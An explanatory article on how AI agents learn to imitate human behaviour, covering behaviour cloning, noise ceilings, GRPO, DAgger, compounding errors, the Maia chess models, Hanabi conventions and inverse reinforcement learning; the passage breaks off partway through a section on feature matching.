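# How AI agents learn to reproduce human behaviour from demonstrations, rewards and feedback

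## What it means to learn a model of a person

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in a situation and picks an action, which affects the situation it faces next. Engineers build most agents to do a task well, but some researchers train them to do it the way people do, including the mistakes and detours. These agents can stand in for people. For example, a simulated customer can try out a website before it opens, and simulated drivers can fill the road around a self-driving car. Such an agent can copy recorded human choices (behaviour cloning), infer a reward that would explain those choices and then pursue it (inverse reinforcement learning), or try different actions and receive a score for how human the result looks. These approaches share a few concepts, which the example of a commuter can introduce.

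A woman drives to work every weekday. Over a year, she takes route A on 70% of days and route B on 30%. Her *situation* is whatever she could take into account before setting off, such as the weather or yesterday's traffic jam, and her *action* is the route she takes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. Going by this record, her policy gives route A a probability of 0.7 and route B a probability of 0.3. A *model of a person* is a learned policy meant to act as a given person, or people in general, would act.

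A *reward* is a number that scores an action or its outcome. If only time matters, the reward for a 30-minute drive could be −30. *Reinforcement learning* means learning a policy by trying actions and making those that earn more reward more likely. A program choosing the commuter's route would try both roads, record how long each takes and gradually choose the quicker one more often. A *rollout* is a run in which the learned policy acts step by step and its actions affect the situations it faces later. In a simulated month of commuting, for example, Monday's jam is part of the situation in which the policy chooses a road on Tuesday.

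### The best route, the usual route and the habit

Suppose a commuter takes route A on 70% of days and route B on 30%. A takes 30 minutes on average and B takes 27. If the reward depends only on travel time, the best policy is to take B every day, and reinforcement learning leads to that policy. A program that outputs its single best guess about her will choose A every day, because A is her most likely choice on any given day. Only a policy that takes A on 70% of days and B on 30% is a model of her.

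Real drivers often don't take the quickest route. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) put GPS devices in the cars of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents for up to thirteen weeks and found that only 13.5% of commuting trips followed the quickest route all the way. The delay was usually small, under 30 seconds on about half of all trips and under five minutes on almost 90%. The drivers were not necessarily making mistakes. Zhu and Levinson point out that a driver may be dropping off a child, stopping for coffee or simply fond of a particular road. Which route counts as best depends on the reward someone has specified, and a reward based only on travel time leaves out these reasons.

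Some of the gap does seem to come from ignorance, though. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) estimated that a significant fraction of commuters on the London Underground do not take their best route. A model of those commuters has to choose the same inferior routes.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a commuter takes route A on 70% of days and route B on the other 30%. A model that always predicts A is right on 70% of days, the best anyone can do knowing only that split. A model that picks a route at random with the commuter's own probabilities matches her choice on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of days. Accuracy therefore ranks the always-A model higher, even though only the random model reproduces her variation. A planner who used the always-A model to estimate traffic on route B would expect no cars there.

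The same thing happens with language models that play survey respondents. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested them on 10,000 answers from twelve countries in the World Values Survey. Always giving each question's most common answer scores 52.6%, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given a description of each respondent. The most accurate model, which Ziaei trained on other questions from the survey, reached 57.9%, but its answers had only half the standard deviation of the human answers, and only 11% for Nigeria.

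A better score looks at the probabilities. The *negative log-likelihood* of a forecast is −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecast gave to what the person then did. It is near zero if the model was nearly sure and right, and it grows without limit as the model comes closer to ruling out what happened. For the commuter, a 70/30 forecast has an expected value of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61.

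A 99/1 forecast does slightly better on A days and terribly on B days:

−0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 = 1.39.

The second forecast names the right route exactly as often as the first. It is even worse than a coin toss, which scores 0.69.

The difference between 1.39 and 0.61 has a name. The *KL divergence* from her policy p to a model q is the sum over actions of p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)], and it measures how much error the model adds to the error that her own variability makes unavoidable. Here it is 0.78. It is not an ordinary distance, because swapping p and q changes the answer:

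| Forecast (A/B) | Negative log-likelihood | KL, commuter first | KL, model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 70/30 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 100/0 | infinite | infinite | 0.36 |

With the commuter first, the sum weights each route by how often she takes it, so it is infinite for a model that rules out route B. With the model first, the sum weights each route by how often the model takes it. Route B then hardly affects the sum if the model rarely takes it, and a model that never takes it has a sum of only 0.36. A learner that has to keep this second sum small can still lose much of the variety in human behaviour.

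### The noise ceiling

No forecast based on the 70/30 split alone can be right more than 70% of the time or have an expected error below 0.61. This limit is the *noise ceiling*, the best that any prediction can do given that people do not always make the same choice in the same situation. A raw score is hard to interpret without it, because an accuracy of 68% would be close to the best possible for this commuter but poor for someone who always makes the same choice.

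In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a percentage. They measure how much a model reduces the error of a naive guess, then divide by the largest reduction possible. For the commuter, a 60/40 forecast has an expected error of 0.63, against 0.69 for the coin toss and 0.61 for the ideal, so it is about 74% complete. They estimate the ideal from data by finding the best prediction for each combination of known features, which works only with many observations of each combination. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard theory of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, although its raw squared error of 67.38 looks high. The best model they used for how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete.

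The best possible accuracy depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose it rains on a quarter of days, and the commuter takes B on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. The commuter still takes B on 30% of days overall. A forecaster who knows whether it is raining can be right 90% of the time, and the lowest possible error falls from 0.61 to 0.33, because the weather explains much of the variation that had looked random.

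*Centaur* (2024), which introduced a language model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, found that the model substantially exceeded the estimated noise ceiling in two experiments. This was possible because the estimate treated each choice as independent, while the model could use the surrounding choices as context. When the model had to predict each response separately, it reached roughly half of the ceiling.

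A ceiling is harder to estimate when several people give different answers. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) calculates an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound comes from predicting each participant's answers from the average of all participants, and the lower bound from predicting them from the average of the other participants. Estimates can also be too low, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) argues for brain recordings, so a model that reaches the estimated ceiling may still fall short of the true one.

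### One person or many

Splits like the commuter's appear in traffic data. For one pair of places, *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) reports mean counts of 2.06 commuters on the highway and 0.94 on local roads, a split of about 69 to 31. These counts combine many people's trips, so they do not show whether each person mixes routes or different people have different fixed habits.

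Suppose two towns each have a hundred drivers who choose between routes A and B every day. In the first town, every driver takes A on a random 70% of days. In the second, seventy drivers always take A and thirty always take B. The pooled records look the same, so a model that isn't given the driver's identity can reach the same average log loss in both towns, 0.61 nats at best. But over any five days, about 17% of drivers in the first town take A every day, compared with 70% in the second. If the model is given each driver's identity, the highest accuracy it can reach rises from 70% to 100% in the second town and stays at 70% in the first.

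Some real travellers behave more like people in the second town. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) followed students over several days and found that about 94% of those who kept to one means of transport took the same route every time. However, Zhu and Levinson report that many drivers in their study used more than one route between the same two points.

A *model of a population* needs to get the overall mix right, while a *model of one person* needs to get that person right. Knowing which groups someone belongs to is not enough for this, because two people with identical demographics can hold sharply different opinions, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. The most we can fairly expect of a model of one person is that it matches their answers as well as they do when asked again. Ziaei cites work by Joon Sung Park and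 colleagues, who built agents from two-hour interviews. The agents matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

### Four tests of likeness

The easiest test to run is *predicting the next action*. The tester shows the model a situation that the person actually faced and compares its action with the recorded one. The model's mistakes cannot accumulate, because every new situation comes from the record. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a simulated computer user built from a language model. It matched 59.8% of 1,208 recorded human actions exactly, compared with 53.7% for an ordinary computer-use agent instructed to behave like a user.

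*Matching behaviour over whole rollouts* is a stricter test. If the commuter never takes B two days running, a model that ignores yesterday's route can match her 70/30 split perfectly and still choose B on two consecutive days 9% of the time. A model that takes one wrong turn can also end up on a street where she has never been, with no record of what she would do there. Chi and colleagues also tested their simulated user on 43 live Windows tasks. Its sequences of actions were closer to people's than those of two comparison agents, but not significantly closer than those of a third, which had a similar computing budget. Its sequences differed from people's about twice as much as people's differed from one another on the same task, and on this relative measure it had no significant advantage over any of the three agents. The live test and the next-action test used different tasks, so comparing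 their figures does not isolate the effect of acting live, but the results do show that a model with a lead on next actions does not necessarily have a clear lead over whole rollouts.

Another approach is to test whether a judge can tell the model's behaviour from a person's. Wang and colleagues showed 360 participants a person's past messages and two replies, one real and one from their trained model, and asked which was the person's own. On Reddit discussions they chose the model's reply half the time, as expected from guessing. On chats with an AI assistant they chose it 57% of the time. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) reports a similar test with 19 evaluators and pairs of videos, and concludes that agents driven by reward are not necessarily human-like.

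A score of 57% is not necessarily better than 50%, as the commuter example shows. Suppose a judge who knows her habits, but not the model's, sees one day from her and one from the always-A model, and picks the more typical day as hers. On 70% of days both take A and the judge guesses, and on the other 30% she takes B and the judge picks the model. The judge therefore picks the model 65% of the time, because it exaggerates her preference for A. If the judge saw a whole month instead of a day, the model's lack of variation would be obvious.

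The hardest test is *responding as people do when circumstances change*. If route A closes, a model that has learned only "70/30" cannot predict what drivers will do. The two towns would also respond differently: everyone in the first already knows route B, while seventy drivers in the second have to learn it. Larcom and colleagues studied a strike on the London Underground that forced many commuters onto unfamiliar routes. The strike led to lasting changes in behaviour, more so among people who lived where the Underground map is more distorted. A model that predicted everyone would return to their old route after the strike would have been wrong, even if it had accurately predicted their journeys in the month before.

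A model can also get the direction of a response wrong. In another comparison by Chi and colleagues, people who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard. The simulated user was estimated to switch more under greater time pressure, although this effect was not statistically significant.

### The forms of human feedback

A learner can use more than a record of what someone did. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 141 papers and described the established forms of feedback. In a *demonstration*, the person carries out the behaviour herself, as in a month of the commuter's GPS tracks. In a *correction*, she changes part of what the agent did ("turn left here instead"). *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes this as a change Δξ to a stretch of behaviour ξ, such that ξ + Δξ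 is preferable to ξ. In a *comparison*, she picks one of two simulated weeks, and in a *score*, she rates a single week, perhaps from 1 to 5. A *comment* describes some feature of the behaviour, such as "I avoid the bridge when it rains". Comments can be as broad or as detailed as the speaker likes, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a system can either convert them into a more structured form or have a language model interpret them directly.

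Demonstrations cover only the situations that the person encountered. Comparisons, scores and corrections have the advantage of being about what the agent did, so they cover the unusual situations it reaches through its own mistakes.

What the person thinks she is being asked matters at least as much as the form of the feedback. Most of this literature is about building agents that do what people would like. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, for instance, generally assumes that a demonstration is optimal by the person's own internal reward. For a model of a person, a demonstration is just a record of what she did, good or bad. The same distinction applies to comparisons. If the commuter is asked which of two weeks is better, she may well pick the one with more of the quicker route B, and training on her answers then produces a better commuter than she is. Asking her which week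 looks more like her own gives answers that reflect what she actually does.

### Turning scores into a policy

Scores and comparisons do not give the agent an action to copy, so it needs a way to turn them into changes to its policy. A *policy-gradient method* adjusts the policy's parameters to make well-scored actions more probable. Much recent work on language models uses one called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a model to reason about mathematics and code.

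The current policy produces a group of outputs for the same question, 16 of them in DeepSeek's case. Something scores each one. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives output i its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. Two mechanisms keep each change small. Clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion. A penalty based on KL divergence, with the learned policy as the first argument, pulls the policy back towards a reference policy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, trains a second network to estimate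 the expected score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each output only with the others in its group. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later version called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation to reduce bias, and another, DAPO, discards questions on which no attempt succeeded.

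This can be applied to the commuter, starting from a policy that already matches her 70/30 split exactly. The reward is 1 for naming the route she took that day and 0 otherwise. If the policy produces a group of four, A, A, A, B, and she took A, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each A gets an advantage of +0.58 and the B gets −1.73. If she took B, the signs flip. Because she takes A on 70% of days, each A averages +0.23 over many days and the B averages −0.69, so training pushes the policy away from the correct split and towards always choosing A.

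The reward causes this collapse. A policy that names A with probability q earns 0.3 + 0.4q on average, which is largest at q = 1, when the policy always names A. Ziaei saw a similar collapse after using GRPO to train a language model with a reward equal to how common each answer was among people in the same country. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, while the spread of answers fell from 73% of the human level to 21%.

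When there are only a few options, *SanSi* (2026) proposes subtracting from the reward the probability that the model gave to the option it chose. If the model gives A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, matching the commuter's real habits, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for naming A and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for naming B, so training doesn't push the policy either way. If the model's probabilities are 99% and 1%, the average reward is −0.29 for A and +0.29 for B, and training moves the policy back towards the commuter's habits. Conversation has no such short list of options. The same person could give many replies to the same message, as Wang and colleagues stress, and the record contains only one of them.

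## Copying recorded choices

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. The learner gets a record of situations and of the actions a person took in them, and training adjusts its policy to make those actions as probable as possible. For N recorded pairs of a situation sᵢ and an action aᵢ, training minimises the average negative log-likelihood

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where θ stands for the numbers that training can change, such as the weights of a neural network. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, defines cloning by the same loss. The method needs no reward, no simulator and no further contact with the person.

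The commuter takes route A on 70% of days, and this loss is lowest when the policy gives A a probability of 0.7. Cloning therefore recovers her habits, whereas a reward for naming the right route pushed the policy towards always choosing A. The loss is very high when the policy rules out something she does, so a clone with too little capacity or data tends to spread its probability too widely, giving some to actions she would never take.

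With continuous actions, such as steering angles, engineers often minimise the squared error instead, which makes the best prediction the average of the actions recorded in that situation. If a driver passes a traffic island on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average is to drive straight into it. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the average stays the same. The policy has to be able to represent a distribution of actions with two separate peaks, one for each side.

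### How small errors accumulate

The cloning loss covers only situations the person encountered, but in a rollout the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters next. Suppose a driver keeps to the middle of her lane, and her clone once steers slightly too far to the right. The next camera image shows the road from 30 centimetres off centre, a view rare in the record. The clone's steering is less reliable there, so it is more likely to make another error and drift further. The record contains no views from a metre off centre, so the clone's output there depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

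If a clone errs on 1% of steps, its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Over those 100 steps, a clone that recovers at once makes one error on average, while a clone that errs at every step after its first mistake makes an average of 37 errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of steps, ε the probability of a mistake in situations the demonstrator meets, and J the expected total cost of a rollout, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

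J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The agent can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each, and that mistake can spoil at most T steps. Multiplying these three numbers gives a bound of T²ε. The table compares this bound with the two clones described above.

| Error rate | Steps | Chance of no error | Errors if it recovers at once | Errors if it never recovers | T²ε |
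|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is uninformative, since a rollout of that length cannot contain more than 100 errors. At 0.1%, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the errors of the clone that never recovers. Errors can therefore grow quadratically in the worst case, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which they do, even though a second mistake can cancel the first. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, its formula for that example gives about 29 wrong predictions.

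### A driver who never needs to recover

ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, is the classic early example. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained the first version on simulated pictures of roads rather than on a person's driving. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a person's driving. The network took in an image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five hidden units and chose among 30 steering directions. After about five minutes of training while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, it could drive the van at 20 miles per hour.

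Pomerleau foresaw that a network trained this way would have no examples of how to get back to the middle of the road, because a person who drives well stays there. He therefore used a computer to shift and rotate each camera image, producing 14 more images of the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to either side, or at an angle of up to 6 degrees. He calculated the steering for each new image with a simple geometric rule that aimed the van at the point the driver had been heading for.

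This worked well for driving, but the network did not learn how the particular driver would recover from a mistake. The steering for the recoveries came from the geometric rule, which only showed the network a way back to the middle of the road. A nervous driver who brakes and overcorrects would have produced the same training examples as a calm one.

The network also failed when a feature it relied on changed position. Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction. In the other direction it swerved from side to side, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left. The person had presumably been steering by the road. Steering by the road and steering by the ditch led to the same actions as long as the ditch stayed on the right, so the training data fit both.

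### Asking people about the learner's own situations

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a procedure from Ross and colleagues that extends the training data to situations the learner reaches through its own actions. In its simplest form, a person first demonstrates the task and the learner trains on the record. The learner then acts, and the person states what she would have done in each situation it reached. The learner trains again on the earlier data and these answers combined, and the cycle repeats.

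In theory, the bound on the extra cost can grow in proportion to T, the number of steps, instead of T². If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, and one mistake adds at most u to the cost when the person takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. When a mistake is hard to undo, u can be as large as T, and the bound still grows with T². But if the cost counts disagreements with the person, u is at most 1. A learner that disagrees with the person on 1% of steps in its own rollouts then averages one disagreement per 100 steps.

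Ross and colleagues tested this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. A person supplied the steering, and the learner was a simple linear controller. The kart trained by ordinary cloning kept falling off the track, and extra laps of demonstration did not help because the laps were all much alike. The kart trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player never saw what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. Players trained with the iterative methods learned to get free.

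DAgger requires a lot of work from the person demonstrating. A lap of the kart track contains about 1,000 decisions, five per second, and from the second round the learner is driving. The person has to keep supplying the steering she would have chosen, even though the kart doesn't follow it. She also has to be available to respond to new situations, so archives aren't enough. Nobody can ask the players of old online chess games what they would have done in a position that a program has just reached. If the aim is to reproduce human behaviour, another problem is that she may describe what she thinks one should do rather than what she would do. For example, a driver asked how she would get out of a skid may not describe how she would react in one.

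### When log loss avoids the growth

The quadratic bound fits deterministic experts better than people. The best single guess about the commuter is wrong on 30% of days, so ε is 0.3 and T²ε says nothing useful after four days. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra gave a different analysis, which Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate. It compares whole rollouts. The squared Hellinger distance between two ways of behaving is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of (√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the probabilities of that rollout under each. It is zero if the two are identical. If a clone trained with log loss has n recorded rollouts and chooses from a finite set of candidate policies that contains the demonstrator's own, then with probability at least 1 − δ

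D² ≤ 2 ln(number of candidates / δ) / n.

The number of steps does not appear in this result. This is possible because the probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest total log loss across the steps is the one that makes the entire record most probable. A longer rollout gives the policy more chances to make mistakes, but it also contains more evidence about the same underlying rule.

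With a million candidates, 10,000 rollouts and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.0034 and D is at most 0.058. For any feature of a rollout scored from 0 to 1, such as whether the commuter ever takes B on two consecutive days, the clone's average is then within 0.058 of the person's. This is the guarantee that matters for modelling a person, because it covers patterns of behaviour over time as well as how successful the behaviour is.

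The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. A clone with a fixed error rate can still go wrong in the way they describe, but under these conditions more data reduces the error fast enough to offset the length of the rollout. The conditions are demanding, since each candidate must use the same rule at every step, or at least the number of candidates must not grow with the length of the rollout. The total reward at stake must not grow with length either, or the guarantee on reward will depend on the horizon. That guarantee is also weaker when demonstrators vary their choices in the same situation. The clone's possible shortfall then shrinks with 1/√n, compared with 1/n when they always choose the same way.

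The most important condition is that the set of candidates contains the person's policy. A commuter who never takes B two days running violates this condition if the model's input leaves out what she did yesterday. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in such cases the error can again grow with the horizon. Even if some candidate is within a squared distance of 0.001 of the person's policy, the one that log loss selects can be at a distance on the order of 0.1 over 100 steps. A limit of this kind applies to any method that adds up a loss for each step, including methods that use the losses from interactive imitation. Another estimator avoids this limit in principle but requires too much computation to be practical.

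Mistakes in the demonstrations are a separate problem. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who usually follows a good policy but does something else with probability η at each step. The amount of data needed to learn the good policy from recordings alone grows like (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. At η = 5%, this factor is 13 for 50 steps, 169 for 100 and about 28,500 for 200. If the learner can instead act and have the noisy expert respond to the situations it reaches, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics, the version of this method suggested by their theory clearly outperformed cloning when the expert was noisy.

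That exponential requirement applies to removing the expert's slips, which a model of a person should keep. Sriraman and colleagues note that cloning does get close to the noisy policy, which is the correct target if the slips are the person's own. But if the noise comes from the recording, as when a GPS trace puts the commuter on a parallel street, the clone copies the GPS errors along with her habits.

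Imitation can fail even more badly when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which errors grow exponentially with the number of steps and longer demonstrations, even infinitely long ones, do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses two remedies: having the policy commit to several actions at a time, and deliberately adding exploration when collecting demonstrations. Policies cloned from human drivers are exposed to this problem, but they can also serve as a fixed reference policy for reinforcement learning.

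### Chess

Chess avoids most of these difficulties. The moves are discrete, the record of the board is exact, and people play vast numbers of games online. Weak players also get into bad positions constantly, and the records show what they did next, whereas ALVINN's driver never left the middle of the road.

The Maia models, developed by a group at the University of Toronto and collaborators, predict the moves, including bad ones, that a human chess player of a given strength will make. Strength is measured by rating, from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. The first Maia, from 2020, was a set of separate networks, each trained on players in one rating band. Maia-2, from 2024, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input, sorted into 11 bands. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses a continuous scale. It learns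 one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and represents any rating in between as a weighted average of the two. A rating of 1500 is represented by 70% of the first list and 30% of the second.

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, played on the chess website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. They resampled the games so that every skill level counted equally. Maia-3's most probable move matched the player's actual move in 57.1% of test positions.

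| Model | Moves matched | Parameters | Sees earlier positions or moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | yes |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% | 5 million | yes |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million | yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | yes |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | no |
| Maia-1, nearest rating | 51.6% | 92 million | no |

Allie's developers, who work on a rival model, built the test set from 884,049 positions in Lichess blitz games played in 2022. It leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and everything after a player first has less than 30 seconds left, when moves become erratic. The 57.1% therefore applies only to blitz moves made after the opening and before either player runs short of time. A model's score over complete games could be quite different, because the exclusions remove both easy and hard positions.

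Monroe and colleagues also found that accuracy rises substantially when the model is given the previous seven positions, but that giving it the previous 31 brings no significant further gain. Under the rules of chess, the current position and a few details such as castling rights determine what can happen next, but people form plans and carry them out over several moves. A clone that is given only the current board cannot represent such a player, which is the failure that Rohatgi and colleagues warn about.

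Next-action accuracy is a limited measure of likeness to human players because it does not show how the model's own errors would accumulate or whether its moves vary as people's do. It is also hard to tell how close 57.1% is to the noise ceiling, because most positions after ten moves have occurred only once. The Maia models also describe the typical player at a given rating, although researchers have adapted such models to individual players.

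### Weak moves from a model that can find better ones

A beginner who leaves a queen under attack has often not noticed the threat. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 also fails to detect such threats when it imitates a beginner. They collected more than a million positions in which the model predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but the best move at every rating above some threshold. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's probability of winning by more than ten percentage points.

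They then trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to read 172 chess concepts from the network's internal activity, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time. For a typical concept, the standard deviation in accuracy across rating levels was only 0.57 percentage points, and probes trained at one level worked at the others. Probes can therefore detect a threat about as accurately when the network plays as a beginner as when it plays as an expert.

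A network may not be able to use information that can be read from it, so Jiao and colleagues intervened to test this. They retrained only the network's last layer, separately for each concept, to output the best move. In the lowest rating band, best-move accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% even when the retraining used only the network's expert-level activity. Layers retrained for one concept did not generally help with others, so the retraining had not simply improved the network's chess overall. In another test, amplifying the internal features linked to a concept raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

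The model could already solve these positions at a higher rating, so the network unsurprisingly has the means to find the good move. The experiment shows that it keeps those means when instructed to play badly. Jiao and colleagues tested only concepts visible on the current board, and long plans may work differently. They also did not test what human beginners represent, and some beginners may well see the threat but fail to act on it.

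A network can copy a beginner's moves without copying what the beginner knows. A teacher could use Maia-2 to predict which blunder a pupil will make, but it may not correctly predict how the pupil will play after someone points out the threat. If the pupil had missed the threat and the network had already detected it, the two may respond differently.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. Experienced players give hints meanings beyond their literal content. In a *finesse*, for example, a hint about one card signals that a partner should play a different one. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures such habits by subtracting how often a play failed from how often it should fail if hints had only their literal meaning.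 A gap of 40 percentage points means that players succeed far more often than the literal information allows.

Researchers trained a network to copy human play from 1,700 games. For comparison, they trained an identical network on the same amount of play by an AI agent. The human clone scored zero in every game it played with a copy of itself. The clone of the AI agent also scored zero in 97.2% of its games, so the human clone's failure doesn't prove that human conventions are especially hard to copy. At this scale, both clones seem to fail mainly because they have too little data for a game where a few failed plays are enough to lose.

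To measure individual habits, Fukushima and Puphal had each clone play 500 games partnered with the original AI agent. They then compared the gaps with those in games between people.

| Situation | People | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|
| Card played after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Card played after a number hint about another card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card played without any hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 |

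The clone fully learned the most common convention, which people and the AI agent share. Its gap for playing the newest card immediately after a colour hint touched it was +59.9 points, compared with +56.8 for the AI agent. The habits in the table, which are largely specific to people, disappeared. The clone still played cards that no hint had touched, but it had not learned when this makes sense, and 95.5% of those plays failed when the card was the newest one.

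The partner may explain part of this. The AI agent hardly ever uses a finesse, so even a clone that had learned the convention perfectly could have mistaken an ordinary hint for one and failed. With the same partner, the clone of the AI agent had a gap of +2.6 on unhinted newest cards, which suggests that the partner doesn't explain the whole −32.0. However, there is no comparison with people playing alongside that agent.

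Fukushima and Puphal found that the losses depended on how rare a habit was in the training games, not on how large its gap was. Plays of unhinted cards made up only about 1% of the human plays in each category, so 1,700 games contain a few hundred examples at most. More data does help. With 20,000 games, the clone of the AI agent reproduced its source's pattern of gaps almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97. The experiment covers only plain cloning on a small record. The stand-ins for human players in an existing Hanabi benchmark were trained on 147,621 games, with reinforcement learning added, and may have kept habits that this clone lost.

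## Inferring the reward behind behaviour

A clone needs examples of nearly every kind of choice it will face. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn more from the same demonstrations by looking for a reward that would explain them. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its modern form. The learner is given the situations, the actions someone took in them, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. It has to find a reward under which those actions were the best available.

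The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes a description of the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose a driver dislikes each minute on the road by one amount and each left turn by another. Those two numbers describe her trips to every address in the city, whereas a policy has to specify which way she turns at every junction for every address. If a new road opens, the policy changes at many junctions, but the two numbers stay the same. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the environment probably makes a learned policy unusable, while the learned reward carries over.

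For a finite set of situations, Ng and Russell proved exactly which rewards qualify. Call the person's action in each situation action 1. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under action 1, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. R lists the reward of each situation, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the further away they are. Action 1 is always a best choice if and only if, for every other action a,

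(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward expected from each situation if the person keeps taking action 1. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference between the expected reward after taking action 1 and after taking action a once instead. The condition holds when no such switch would lead to more reward.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as do many others. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the person's actions score much higher than the next-best ones, and which are zero in most situations.

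The requirement that people choose optimally is a more serious obstacle to modelling them. The 70/30 commuter can be choosing optimally only if her two routes are equally good. But a reward that makes them equally good fits a 50/50 or a 99/1 split just as well. It also predicts that adding even the smallest toll to A would make her stop taking it entirely.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to perform as well as someone without finding out which reward is hers. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes driven and left turns made:

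r(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of situation s and w lists their weights. The total reward of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the policy's expected feature totals, with later steps discounted. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and a policy's totals lie within ε of the person's, then its total reward lies within ε of hers. This holds for every such w, so the learner never needs the true one.

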